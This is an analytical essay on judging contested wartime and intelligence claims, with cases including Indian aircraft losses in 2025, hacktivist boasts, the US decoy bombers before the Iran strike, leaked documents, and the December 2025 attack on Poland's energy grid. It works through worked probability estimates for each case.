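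India did not at first confirm any losses. Indian news outlets reported losses shortly after the raid but later deleted the reports, probably under official pressure, according to *Operation Sindoor* in the analyst's newsletter Missile Matters. The authorities blocked the news site The Wire for about a day, until it agreed to take down an article on Pakistan's claim to have shot down a Rafale. PIB labelled as false a China Daily report that at least three Indian jets had crashed in Kashmir. The report may have had the location wrong, but outside analysts later identified three Indian aircraft from wreckage.

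Deletions and denials usually count against a story, but these were weak evidence because India had a motive to suppress the story whether or not it was true. The early Indian reports were better evidence, since newspapers in a country at war rarely invent their own side's losses.

Genuine and false evidence circulated together. Pakistani accounts posted photographs of Indian MiG-29s that had crashed in earlier years and called them Rafales. Fact-checkers rightly rejected the pictures, but a recycled photograph does not show that the claim it was posted to support is false. A forecaster who had seen several such pictures debunked might easily have concluded that no jet had gone down.

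Analysts who worked from real wreckage identified one Rafale, one Mirage 2000 and a third aircraft that was either a MiG-29 or a Su-30. The third aircraft's type remains uncertain because both models use the type of ejection seat seen in the pictures. Fontanellaz identified the same three aircraft in 2026 and gave the Rafale's serial number, BS001. The two analyses may not be independent, since both rely on images of the debris.

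According to the Chinese news report *印度不肯公布战损，英国报告：印军“阵风”又少3架* (观察者网, 2026), American officials said at the time that Pakistan had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, including a Rafale, and France's armed forces chief later confirmed the loss of one Rafale.

On 31 May, 24 days after the raid, India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, told Bloomberg that India had lost aircraft. ThePrint reports that he called the claim of six losses "absolutely incorrect" and said that "numbers are not important." He gave no figure, so his denial leaves open any number other than six.

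India's silence before then was nearly worthless as evidence of whether it had lost aircraft. Suppose that a government that had lost aircraft would refuse to confirm it for several weeks with probability 0.9, and that one that had lost none would be equally vague with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, which lowers a 70% belief in the losses only to 68%. The second probability is probably too high, because an air force with all its jets intact could have shown them to journalists. If it would have kept quiet only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and the silence raises the belief to about 78%. Official silence is more informative about whether a government has taken a prisoner, because it would want to announce the capture.

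The total is still in dispute. Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the trade publisher FlightGlobal listed 32 active Indian Rafales, down from 35 a year earlier, and seven Pakistani Erieye radar aircraft, down from nine. India had bought 36 Rafales, so four are missing from the list, the same number as in Pakistan's latest claim. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the database relies on sightings, flight tracking and public defence information, FlightGlobal did not say why the aircraft had left the list, and three of the four disappeared from it more than six months after the fighting.

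Indian officials reply that the air force did not supply the numbers, and that a maintenance tender issued in June 2026 covers all 36 Rafales. IANS's *Disinformation debunked* (2026) presents the tender as proof that India lost none, but a government that wanted to hide a loss would also write 36. The tender's roughly 2,250 flying hours over five months work out to about 63 per aircraft for a fleet of 36 or 70 for a fleet of 32, and both rates are plausible. The photographs of BS001 are better evidence than either list. They make the loss of one Rafale close to certain, but two, three or four losses remain possible.

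### More than 100 claimed hacks

Hacktivist groups, which claim cyberattacks for a political cause, announced more than 100 successful attacks on Indian targets in May 2025. In *Brief Disruptions, Bold Claims* (2025), Pagilla Manohar Reddy of the security company CloudSEK examines some of the best-known claims. Several involve denial of service, which floods a website with traffic until it stops responding, or defacement, which replaces its pages.

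| Claim | What CloudSEK found |
|---|---|
| 247 GB stolen from the government's National Informatics Centre | A 1.5 GB sample held public marketing material and media files |
| Over a million citizens' records taken from the Election Commission | Genuine records, but first leaked in 2023 |
| About 40 college and medical websites defaced | All the named sites were working normally |
| Websites of the prime minister, president and ministries knocked offline | Sites working; any outage probably lasted under five minutes |
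| A million case records taken from the Andhra Pradesh High Court | Mostly public case data, but also some password hashes |
| Personal data of army personnel leaked | Names, emails and phone numbers did not match; fabricated or misattributed |
| The national cyber-response team and testing agency knocked offline | No observable outage |

None of the seven claims was accurate as the hackers stated it, although the password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) were a real security problem for the court. These results don't give an error rate for all 100 or more claims, because Reddy gave individual findings only for these seven, and the most extravagant claims probably attracted the most scrutiny.

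The checks also differ in strength. The 1.5 GB sample was only 0.6% of the data the hackers claimed to have stolen, but hackers choose samples to impress, so one full of marketing material is strong evidence that they had nothing better. Visiting a website a few days later is a much weaker test, because a site defaced on Thursday may be working again by Sunday.

CloudSEK sells threat monitoring, and its report played down the hacktivists while warning of another threat that its customers would want to detect. Most press coverage offers no independent check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hacktivist Attacks on India Overstated Amid APT36 Espionage Threat* (2025) and BOOM both repeated Reddy's findings but altered one. They wrote that defaced sites had been quickly restored, which implies that the defacements happened, whereas Reddy had found only that the sites were working.

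The police in the Indian state of Maharashtra provide a partly separate check. Their cybercrime agency counted about 1.5 million attacks on Indian websites after the Pahalgam killings, of which 150 succeeded, according to Organiser's *Pakistan-allied hackers launched 1.5 Million cyber attacks on India since Pahalgam strike* (2025). The successful attacks included defacements of the websites of a town council and a military nursing college. The agency's head, Yashasvi Yadav, rejected claims that hackers had breached aviation systems, municipal networks and the Election Commission. Yadav and Reddy agree on the Election Commission, but the police's agreement is weaker evidence than a neutral investigator's would be, because they are part of a government with reasons to play down breaches.

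Dividing 150 successful attacks by 1.5 million attempted ones gives a success rate of 0.01%. This rate measures how often attempts succeed, which has little to do with how reliable hackers' claims are, and it depends on whether a flood of traffic counts as one attack or as thousands. The 150 successes suggest that a claim to have defaced an obscure website is often true, but they do not make a claim to have emptied a ministry's servers any more credible.

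Hacktivists have good reasons to exaggerate, because announcements take almost no effort, attract attention whether or not they are true, and concern systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Reddy notes that many groups use screenshots to make outages of five to ten minutes look serious, a tactic that had not changed in over two years. If one named ministry in 200 suffers a serious breach in a week like this, and a claim is ten times as likely after a real breach as without one, the probability of a breach after a claim is only about 5%.

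The more serious intruders made no public claims. APT36, a threat cluster that researchers believe has links to Pakistan, began sending Indian officials fake documents about the Pahalgam attack within 48 hours of the attack. Opening the documents could install software that copied files and took screenshots. A forecaster who estimated the cyber threat by counting public claims would have missed this campaign.

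### Pressure to escalate

Many observers thought the false reports made a wider war more likely. Khan and colleagues wrote that the reports contributed to real-world escalation, an argument they repeated in *The information crisis that brought India and Pakistan to the brink* (Tech Policy Press). The disinformation researcher Joyojeet Pal warned that online nationalism can force a government to act (Hindi 2025, *Pal*). The false stories reached people in power, including Kiren Rijiju, an Indian government minister who shared the claim about Karachi port.

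This is evidence of pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pressure changed a decision. Nobody has identified an order that either government gave because of a false report, and the ceasefire came less than two days after the night of the Karachi story. Pakistan's government could check its own port within minutes. The reports mainly misled the Indian public, whose expectations of victory could have made a ceasefire harder to accept. A false report that a government could not check, such as one about preparations across the border, would have been more dangerous.

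A forecaster could reasonably have raised their estimate of the chance of escalation slightly that night. A large increase would have required signs that officials believed the stories, and the Indian military never mentioned an attack on Karachi in its briefings.

### Probabilities after an hour, a day and a month

The figures below are judgements about what the evidence supported, counting from when each claim appeared.

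| Claim | One hour | One day | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Indian navy destroyed Karachi port | 8% | under 1% | near 0 |
| Indian forces captured Islamabad | under 1% | near 0 | near 0 |
| India captured a Pakistani pilot | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| India lost at least one aircraft | 45% | 90% | 99% |
| India lost at least one Rafale | 25% | 75% | 90% |
| India lost five or more aircraft | 10% | 15% | 10% |
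| Hackers stole a large store of secret government data | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Hackers briefly disrupted a named website | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The port estimate starts from a 3% chance of such an attack that night. Channels that were copying one another would have reported an attack with probability 0.9 if it had happened and perhaps 0.3 if it had not. That ratio of 3 raises the estimate to about 8%. The Islamabad estimate is lower because an army needs days to take a capital, and nobody had reported a ground invasion that morning.

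The chance that India lost at least one jet starts higher, at perhaps 30%, because an attacker may well lose a jet when raiding a country with a modern air force. Pakistan would have claimed a success with probability 0.95 if it had shot one down and perhaps 0.5 if it had not, so its claim raises the chance to 45%. If Indian newspapers were five times as likely to report losses if they had happened as if they had not, their stories raise it to 80%, and identifiable wreckage raises it to 90%. The chance that Pakistan's total is right stays near 10% because the wreckage accounts for only three aircraft. It does not fall further because the jets came down on Indian territory, where the authorities could keep photographers away.

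A forecaster who gave the port story a 90% probability would have a Brier score of 0.81 on that question, compared with 0.006 for one who gave it 8%. The five-minute outages are harder to score because they leave almost no evidence to check.

When a question resolves on an official admission, the chance of that admission needs a separate forecast from the chance that the event happened. On 8 May, even someone certain that India had lost a jet might have given only a 40% chance that a senior officer would say so by the end of the month. Chauhan said so on 31 May. A forecast that India would publish how many jets it had lost in total would still be unresolved in November 2026.

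## Information planted or leaked by states: decoy bombers and three documents

India withheld evidence by staying silent about its lost aircraft. In June 2025 the United States went further and deliberately supplied misleading evidence. It sent bombers west over the Pacific, where amateur plane-watchers were sure to notice them, while seven others flew east to bomb Iran. This was state-planted information, which is material that a government, or someone acting for it, circulates to mislead or influence people. Three well-known leaks of recent years also misled people, each in a different way, even though they contained genuine documents.

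### The bombers that flew west

After Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, forecasters wanted to know whether the United States would join in. Much of the attention went to the B-2 stealth bomber, the only American bomber able to drop the 30,000-pound bomb designed for targets as deep as Fordo, Iran's enrichment plant under a mountain. All 19 B-2s are based at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, according to ABC News' *What to know about the US B-2 bombers heading to Guam* (2025).

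Flight-tracking sites rely mainly on ADS-B, a radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its own position. Stealth bombers can fly without broadcasting it, so people who wanted to follow the B-2s watched the tankers that refuel them.

On Thursday 19 June, the White House press secretary read out a statement in which President Trump promised a decision on Iran "within the next two weeks", citing a "substantial chance of negotiations". The statement was almost entirely a deception, according to The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025). Trump ordered the attack less than 30 hours later.

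The public events in the timetable below come mainly from Flightradar24's *Following the fuel* and the investigative outlet Hunterbrook. The hidden events come mainly from the Pentagon briefing in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025) and from *B-2 Stealth Bombers over Iran* by the Japanese defence researcher Aita (2025). Times are for Washington, four hours behind UTC.

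| Time | What the public could see | What was also happening |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 20 June, 5 p.m. | Trump is on his way to a fundraiser in New Jersey | He orders the mission |
| 11:13 p.m. | Eight tankers leave Oklahoma, fly to Missouri and turn west | Decoy B-2s leave Whiteman for the Pacific |
| Sat 21 June, 12:01 a.m. | Nothing on tracking sites | Seven armed B-2s begin to take off and head east |
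| 1 a.m. | Hunterbrook reports B-2s in the air | The armed group keeps radio traffic to a minimum |
| 6:37 a.m. | An aviation site reports B-2s over the Pacific, bound for Guam | The armed group is on its way across the Atlantic |
| Later that day | Unnamed officials name Guam as the destination | Trump gives the final go-ahead in the afternoon |
| 5 p.m. | News media still describe Trump as undecided | A submarine fires more than two dozen cruise missiles |
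| 6:40 p.m. | Nothing on tracking sites | The first bombs fall on Fordo, at 2:10 a.m. Iranian time |
| 11:35 p.m. | Six tankers appear west of Crete, the first public track of the eastern route | The bombers are flying home |

The lead tanker over Missouri became the most tracked flight in the world. What people saw that night was real, as was the air traffic recording Hunterbrook found, in which a controller cleared a tanker to refuel "MYTEE21", a callsign B-2s had used before. But observers wrongly inferred that these bombers would carry out any strike, which would therefore have to wait until they had landed somewhere. Experts took the flight for possible pre-positioning, according to *US bombing of Iran started with a fake-out* (2025), a Reuters report reprinted in The Fiji Times.

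Even the size of the decoy group is uncertain. The War Zone's *B-2 Used As Decoy For Iran Strike Mission Is Stuck In Hawaii* suggests that as few as two bombers took part, with enough tankers for a larger force, while a tracker on X counted at least six. The New York Times and Aita both write that the decoys flew with their transponders on, but Flightradar24 says that no B-2 ever appeared on its site. Its users were watching tankers and inferring that bombers were with them.

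Officials then appeared to confirm the story. ABC's two sources said that the bombers were going to Guam and had no orders beyond it. *US B-2 bombers head to Gaum amid Israel-Iran tensions* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reports that two US officials told Reuters much the same. Nobody outside the two newsrooms can tell whether they relied on the same people. The sources may well have been honest. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that only an extremely small number of planners and leaders knew of the deception, and many senior officials learned of the attack from Trump's post that evening. The decoys may even have had no orders beyond Guam.

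Trackers, ABC and Reuters agreed, but this showed only that some B-2s had flown west. They were all looking at the same staged movement, and none could report on the rest of the fleet.

Some clues suggested otherwise. According to The War Zone, Guam did not quite make sense as a destination even then. The Aviationist's *B-2 Stealth Bombers Depart Whiteman AFB for Andersen AFB, Guam* (2025), the early report in the timetable, explained that bombers flying from Guam to Iran would have to cross other countries, which makes secrecy harder. It also noted that B-2s had flown from Missouri to bomb Afghanistan in a single 44-hour mission in 2001, so a non-stop attack was a known possibility.

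The best clue came from a resident of Warsaw, Missouri, who posted on Facebook and X that "9 b2's just flew over Warsaw headed due east." Hunterbrook published this along with the westward tracks. The witness was right about the direction but wrong about the number, since the strike force had seven bombers. Hunterbrook did not know at the time which group was the strike force, though it presents the episode, its own scoop, as a triumph of open-source intelligence.

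The bombs fell about 19 and a half hours after the tankers left Oklahoma, and Caine confirmed the decoy on Sunday morning. Corrections rarely come this quickly or from such a good source, but this one still came too late for anyone who had forecast no strike on Saturday.

### What a watched sensor is worth

The crew of a military aircraft decides whether to broadcast its position to public flight trackers. Flightradar24 explains that military aircraft appear on its site "because they want to." A track is therefore closer to a statement by the air force than to a measurement, and the forecaster has to ask when the air force would want the aircraft to be seen.

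Suppose that on Friday night a forecaster gave a 15% chance of an American strike within 24 hours, and then the westward flight appeared. If no strike was coming that day, the chance of seeing such a flight might be 0.2, since the United States could be moving bombers closer or putting pressure on Iran. If a strike was coming and the planners paid no attention to trackers, the chance might be only 0.04, because the attacking bombers would be flying the other way. The likelihood ratio is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, and the probability of a strike drops from 15% to about 3%.

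Now suppose that the planners know about the trackers and would stage a visible decoy in one strike out of four. The chance of seeing the flight before a strike becomes

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.28

The ratio is now 0.28 / 0.2 = 1.4, and the probability rises to about 20%. The track that looked like strong evidence against an attack is now very slight evidence for one. These figures are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. If one strike in six involved a decoy, the ratio would be exactly 1, and the flight would not change the probability of an attack the next day.

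By 2025 it was well known that the Pentagon was aware of people tracking its flights, which was reason enough to be wary of this one without knowing it was a decoy. According to The New York Times, military officials feared that Trump's posts, one of which told everyone to evacuate Tehran, were giving Iran too much warning, so they added the decoy to create confusion.

A source loses more value the easier it is to fool. Planners can send out a few bombers and some tankers for a night with little effort, but they could not easily have arranged what people in Missouri saw in the sky. Residents are poor observers in most respects, but the post about eastbound bombers therefore kept whatever value it had. If such a post were three times as likely before a strike as on a night without one, it would have raised the 20% probability to about 43%. The factor should not be much larger than three, because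 aircraft turn after take-off and people misjudge directions in the dark.

### What the build-up still justified

Harder evidence appeared in the week before the attack. From 15 June, American tankers and transport aircraft crossed the Atlantic in unusual numbers. F-22 fighters followed, and a second aircraft carrier was on its way to the Middle East. About 30 tankers took part in the operation, and Aita notes that they had deployed in advance to bases in Germany, Spain and elsewhere. The strike force needed these tankers, so the Pentagon could not have attacked without deploying them.

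The build-up was expensive, but it did not prove that an attack would follow, because a government that only wants to frighten Iran or help defend Israel also moves tankers. A forecaster might have started with a 30% chance of an American strike within four weeks, and judged the probability of seeing this build-up to be 0.9 if a strike was coming and 0.4 if not. That likelihood ratio of 2.25 would raise the chance to 49%. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Trump had approved preparations but had not given the final order. If the forecaster assigned that report a ratio of 1.5, the chance would rise to about 59%.

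The final forecast of the 125 participants on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open was lower, at 38%. Their question, *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2025), asked about a strike before 18 July and closed at 7:30 p.m. on 21 June, after the first bombs fell but before Trump announced them. A 38% forecast scores 0.38 on the Brier scale, while a 59% forecast scores 0.17. A single question cannot show that the crowd was badly calibrated, but the visible evidence supported a higher forecast, and the "two weeks" statement and the Guam story both gave people reasons to go lower.

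RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025) gives a second crowd's final forecast as 92% for a strike before 1 August. This number is not comparable with the first crowd's, though it seems much better. The question did not resolve until 23 June, so the last daily average probably includes people who had already heard about the strike.

Forecasters needed to estimate separately whether a strike would come and when, a distinction that *Whether Is Not When* (2026) draws for prices on the betting site Polymarket. The decoy was meant to mislead people about the timing. Bombers flying to Guam would, if anything, have made an eventual attack look more likely, but they suggested it was still days off. Trump's statement also affected expectations about timing, though it was not false if taken literally, since two days is within two weeks. A forecaster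 who spread the 59% evenly over the four weeks would have given about 4% to the first two days. That is too low for a force already in position, because surprise helps an attacker most before the other side has finished preparing. About 15% for any one day that weekend was reasonable.

Even someone with access to the plan could not have justified certainty. Trump could still revoke Friday evening's order, and he had called off strikes on Iran at the last minute in 2019. Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025) reports that he gave the final go-ahead only on Saturday afternoon, as the bombers were about to go into full radio silence. The sources also call for some caution. The evidence for the decoy is Caine's public account and the aircraft that did not attack. The claim that "two weeks" was a calculated ruse comes largely from unnamed advisers, and Axios notes that Trump's aides go to great lengths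 to present him as being in total command. One official told Axios that Trump would have aborted the mission if a diplomatic opening had appeared. Trump may have meant "two weeks" both as cover and as a real last chance.

### The Discord files: genuine documents and an altered copy

In early April 2023, photographs of secret American briefing papers, many about the war in Ukraine, spread on Telegram and Twitter. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had been sharing such material with a small group on Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players. Bellingcat traced copies to Discord servers where users had posted them in early March, so the files had been semi-public for at least a month.

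One slide with American estimates of the war dead put Russia's losses at 35,500 to 43,000 killed and Ukraine's at 16,000 to 17,500. An altered version, which circulated on pro-Russian Telegram channels from 5 April, put Russia's losses at 16,000 to 17,500 and Ukraine's at 61,000 to 71,500. Someone had moved Ukraine's range to the Russian line, then swapped the first two digits of each number to make the new Ukrainian range. It is not known who altered the slide or whether a state planted the altered copy.

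The alteration came to light within about a day, when American newspapers reported it in their first articles on the leak on 6 April. The FBI arrested the leaker, Teixeira, on 13 April. He later pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

A forecaster who saw the altered slide on the first day had good reason to doubt it, because Britain's defence ministry had estimated in February that 40,000 to 60,000 Russian soldiers had died, and the Pentagon had no obvious reason to put the number at less than half that. Once both versions were circulating, at most one could be genuine, and the one that had been online longer agreed with the public estimates.

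It was harder to judge whether the rest of the files were genuine. By the evening of 7 April, a 90% chance that most of them were would have been a fair estimate, despite the one proven alteration. The US Justice Department had opened an inquiry into the leak that day, which it would have been much less likely to do if the documents had been forgeries. Some governments cast doubt on the files. An adviser to Ukraine's president called them fictitious, and South Korea's presidential office, which the papers showed the Americans had spied on, said that much of the material was false.

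Genuine files can still be wrong. One correctly predicted that Ukraine's spring offensive would bring only modest territorial gains. Another projected that Ukraine would run out of missiles for its two main Soviet-era air-defence systems by mid-April and early May. That projection assumed the current rate of use would continue, and the air defences did not collapse. Ukraine's allies already had strong reasons to prevent a collapse and the leak gave them another, so this is another case of evidence affecting the event it describes.

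A leaked document can be altered and still have authentic content. In October 2024, two documents about Israeli preparations for a strike on Iran appeared on Telegram. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, had leaked them, and The Intercept (2025) reports that he admitted passing on five secret or top-secret documents that spring and ten more in the autumn. According to The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution*, the published copies had been altered to hide who printed them, and the government confirmed that the documents were authentic. Israel attacked Iran on 26 October, about a week after they appeared, so anyone who had dismissed them because of the visible tampering would have missed good evidence.

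### The Bild document: a genuine paper and a choice of what to show

On 6 September 2024 the German newspaper Bild claimed that Hamas's strategy in the Gaza hostage talks was to draw out the negotiations and put psychological pressure on the hostages' families and the Israeli public. Israeli soldiers had found the bodies of six murdered hostages in a tunnel a few days earlier, and large crowds were demanding that the government reach a deal. The article suggested that Hamas was to blame for the deadlock and that the protests were helping Hamas. Prime Minister Netanyahu cited the article to his cabinet two days later.

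Within days the Israeli army said that the paper was old and that middle-ranking members of Hamas, not the group's leader, Yahya Sinwar, had drafted it as a recommendation. Critics accused Bild's sources of showing the newspaper only what suited their case. The document was genuine, which is why the army opened an inquiry into the leak.

The public learned who was under suspicion after about two months. In November 2024, prosecutors indicted Eli Feldstein, a former spokesman in Netanyahu's office, and Ari Rosenfeld, a reservist in military intelligence. In June 2026 they also indicted Jonatan Urich, a senior adviser to the prime minister. Urich is charged with disclosing and possessing classified information and destroying evidence, with intent to harm national security, according to *Netanyahu adviser indicted for leaking classified intelligence to foreign media* (Bandel, 2026).

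Prosecutors allege that Rosenfeld copied material from closed army systems and met Feldstein in a synagogue inside the military headquarters in Tel Aviv. IsraelInfo's *Дело о «сливе» в Bild* recounts the indictment's allegation that Feldstein told Urich on 6 June 2024 that a senior source had sensational material for the prime minister. Prosecutors say that when the military censor barred publication in Israel, Feldstein worked with Urich and others to get the contents published abroad to influence the debate after the hostages' deaths.

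The defendants are due to answer the charges in court for the first time on 15 December 2026, more than two years after the first indictment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bild leak defendants Urich, Feldstein, Rosenfeld to respond to charges*. Urich denies the allegations. His lawyers call the indictment "wrong and detached from the evidence" and say a judge who reviewed the case found nothing to implicate him. Rosenfeld says Feldstein falsely claimed to have a security clearance and to be acting with the prime minister's office. Rosenfeld's lawyers say the prosecution relies heavily on Feldstein's statements, which they call contradictory, and hid its attempts to recruit Feldstein as a state witness, according to The Jerusalem Post. They have since asked for a hearing on cancelling the indictment (Walla's *פרשת הבילד*) and shown the court messages between Rosenfeld and Feldstein (Maariv's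 *ארי רוזנפלד מנסה לשפר עמדות*).

A verdict may not settle the question that matters most to forecasters, whether Bild's account of Hamas's position was fair. The charges concern the handling of secrets, so the court could convict all three without ruling on that.

On the first day, a reader could not have known about the synagogue or the censor, but could see that an Israeli intelligence document had reached the public through a German tabloid when it was most useful to one side of an Israeli argument. That is a reason to consider how someone chose it. Suppose Israeli intelligence held 100 Hamas papers on the talks, and each had a 2% chance of containing lines this harsh even if Hamas sincerely wanted a deal. The chance of at least one such paper is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A leaker with access to all the papers and a point to prove would probably have found one even if Hamas wanted a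 deal. The paper's existence is then weak evidence about Hamas's intentions, with a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15.

The same reasoning would not apply to a document picked at random, or to a complete set. Forecasters estimating the chance of a hostage deal that autumn should therefore have barely changed their estimates because of Bild's report. Hamas and Israel did reach a deal in January 2025, which is compatible with almost any reading of the document.

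In the same week, a second foreign newspaper, the Jewish Chronicle of London, appeared to corroborate the story by reporting that Sinwar planned to smuggle hostages out of Gaza. It withdrew the article about a week later, after doubts arose about the author.

### The damage assessment: a genuine first guess

American officials disagreed about the results of the strike on Iran within hours. Trump announced that the sites were "completely and totally obliterated". At the Sunday morning briefing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Iran's nuclear ambitions "have been obliterated", while Caine said it would be "way too early" to comment on what might still be there.

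On 24 June, CNN and The New York Times reported a first assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. The administration did not dispute that the document was real. It replied, correctly, that the assessment was preliminary and that the agency had given it low confidence.

| Date in 2025 | Who | Judgement |
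|---|---|---|
| 22 June | General Caine | Extremely severe damage at all three sites; too early to say what remains |
| 24 June (leak) | DIA | A few months' delay, with low confidence |
| 25 June | CIA director John Ratcliffe | Severe damage; key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| 25 June | Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard | Facilities destroyed; Iran would have to rebuild all three entirely |
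| Late June | Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's nuclear agency | Iran could be enriching again within months |
| 2 July | Pentagon spokesman | One to two years' delay, probably closer to two |

Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) describes the 26 June news conference, where Hegseth attacked reporters by name and Caine was again more reserved. By 1 July Aita still found little conclusive information about whether the programme had stopped working.

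The estimates conflict less than the argument about them suggested, because they measure different things. Rebuilding three ruined plants could take years even if Iran could start a small number of surviving centrifuges elsewhere within months. The location of Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium, which Vice President JD Vance acknowledged the day after the attack was an open question, matters more to the estimate for starting centrifuges than to the one for rebuilding plants. "How far back is the programme?" was a poor forecasting question unless it specified what Iran had to be able to do.

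A confidence level rates the evidence behind a judgement and gives little indication of whether the judgement is true, but many readers took "low confidence" to mean that the assessment was probably wrong. The same ratings cause the same confusion in reports on cyberattacks. Suppose a forecaster had thought it 50% likely, before the leak, that Iran could resume enrichment within six months. An early assessment based on satellites and intercepts might produce an estimate of "a few months" with probability 0.6 if that was true and 0.35 if it was not. The ratio is 1.7, so the forecast should have risen to about 63%. Someone who treated the leak as an established finding would have gone to 90%, and someone who took "low confidence" to mean "false" would have lowered the forecast.

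All of this was possible on the first day. The word "preliminary" was in the reports, and no agency can see into a collapsed tunnel within two days. A reader could also have guessed that both sides were choosing what to release. Somebody leaked the assessment that contradicted the president, and the officials who answered it released only conclusions that supported him. In August Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Whatever the reason, analysts who saw this may be slower to write an unwelcome estimate, so later official assessments that agree with the president deserve a little less weight.

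No event settled the dispute. Iran's foreign minister said in November 2025 that the country was not enriching uranium because of the damage to its facilities. His statement is slight evidence against "a few months", but Iran may have chosen to wait because a restart would have risked another attack. The United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, which made it impossible to observe how long recovery from the first strike would have taken.

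### How often leaks turn out to be planted

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often leaked documents turn out to be planted. A forecaster who wants a base rate has only famous cases, which are a biased sample. The four main cases above, for example, were all included because something about them misled people.

Whether the public learns the truth about a deception or leak depends on who has a reason to reveal it. The Pentagon revealed its decoy within a day because it was proud that the operation had worked. A deception that a government hopes to use again, or one that fooled nobody, is less likely to come out. Governments prosecute people for disclosing real secrets, so nearly every leak that reaches court is authentic, as with Teixeira and Rahman. Fact-checkers mostly publish refutations, so a count based on their files would suggest that most leaks are fake. A genuine document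 that a government planted on a friendly reporter may never reach the courts or fact-checkers, because the government has no wish to investigate itself. The Bild case came to court partly because the army and the prime minister's office had different interests.

Suppose 20 of 100 leaks are planted. Investigators expose a quarter of the planted leaks (5), and somebody confirms 60% of the 80 honest ones (48). The other 47 remain undecided.

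| Treatment of the 47 undecided leaks | Share planted |
|---|---|
| Count them as honest | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| Leave them out | 5 of 53, or 9% |
| Count them as planted | 52 of 100, or 52% |
| True share in this example | 20% |

Leaving out the undecided cases is usually the most defensible choice, but here it gives less than half the true rate, assuming planted leaks are harder to settle than honest ones. If they were easier to settle, the estimate would be too high, and there is no good evidence on which is true. A forecaster may do better to estimate the risk that a particular leak was planted, based on who had access to the material, who gains from its release that week, and how many other documents the leaker could have chosen.

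## Who attacked Poland's energy sector in December 2025?

Hacktivists often exaggerated the attacks they claimed in May 2025, but the attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 certainly happened. Investigators disagree about who carried it out. Two security companies blamed hackers from Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Polish investigators found signs of another group, which Western governments tie to Russia's security service, the FSB. None of them pointed to a country other than Russia.

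### What the attackers did

The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published on 30 January 2026 by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. The attackers entered at least 30 wind and solar farms through FortiGate devices, which are firewalls that also let staff connect remotely. The devices' login pages were open to the internet and asked only for a password. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms. They then disabled the controllers that connect each farm to the grid operator, loading corrupted software onto some and deleting the files on others. Operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity.

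The same morning, the attackers tried to spread a wiper, a program that destroys files, through the network of a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in the network since at least March and had stolen passwords and documents. Security software stopped the wiper, which investigators named DynoWiper, on more than 100 machines where it had already started, and a modified version failed later that day. A different wiper, probably written largely by a language model, hit a manufacturer with no connection to the other victims.

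Seven months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers had used a wind farm's mobile router to enter a private network run by the grid operator, and from there reached a plant controller that still had its default password. At about 7 a.m. they stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restarted both quickly, and no customer lost heat or power.

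Officials described a greater danger than the technical findings support. According to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*, a senior Polish minister said the attack had come "very close" to causing a blackout. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* states that 500,000 citizens could have lost electricity. But the half million in the Polish report are heat customers of one plant, and CERT Polska calculated that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid. The attack on the second plant shows that physical disruption was possible, though disrupting a turbine at a small plant is far less serious than a national blackout.

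An early public clue to that second plant came in mid-January, when Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the attackers had targeted two heat and power plants, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. The technical report two weeks later covered only one. A reader who noticed the difference could not have known which count was right, but had reason to doubt that the report was complete.

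### How ESET and Dragos reached Sandworm

Investigators usually identify hackers by comparing an attack with earlier ones, which they have sorted into threat clusters, or sets of intrusions that are probably one actor's work. Connecting a cluster to a government agency is a separate step that usually depends on indictments or government intelligence. An investigator who is 80% sure of the cluster, and 95% sure that the cluster belongs to a given agency, should be only about 76% sure of the agency on that evidence.

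Companies also give the same group different names. Microsoft uses the name Seashell Blizzard for Sandworm, the group behind the 2015 and 2016 power cuts in Ukraine. Investigators commonly identify Sandworm with the GRU's Unit 74455. CERT Polska found signs of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra, CrowdStrike calls Berserk Bear, Microsoft calls Ghost Blizzard and Symantec calls Dragonfly. The FBI ties that group to the FSB's Center 16, a signals intelligence unit.

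The Slovak company ESET named Sandworm on 23 January, with medium confidence. Its software was running at the large plant and had blocked DynoWiper there, so it had the malware. It had little else, because it could not see how the attackers had first got in. In a longer analysis a week or so later, ESET set out its reasons:

- DynoWiper works much like ZOV, a wiper used against a Ukrainian bank or similar institution in November 2025, which the company attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. Both skip certain system folders and treat small and large files differently.
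- The attackers spread the wiper through Group Policy, the Windows feature that administrators use to change settings on every computer in an organisation. Sandworm usually does the same.
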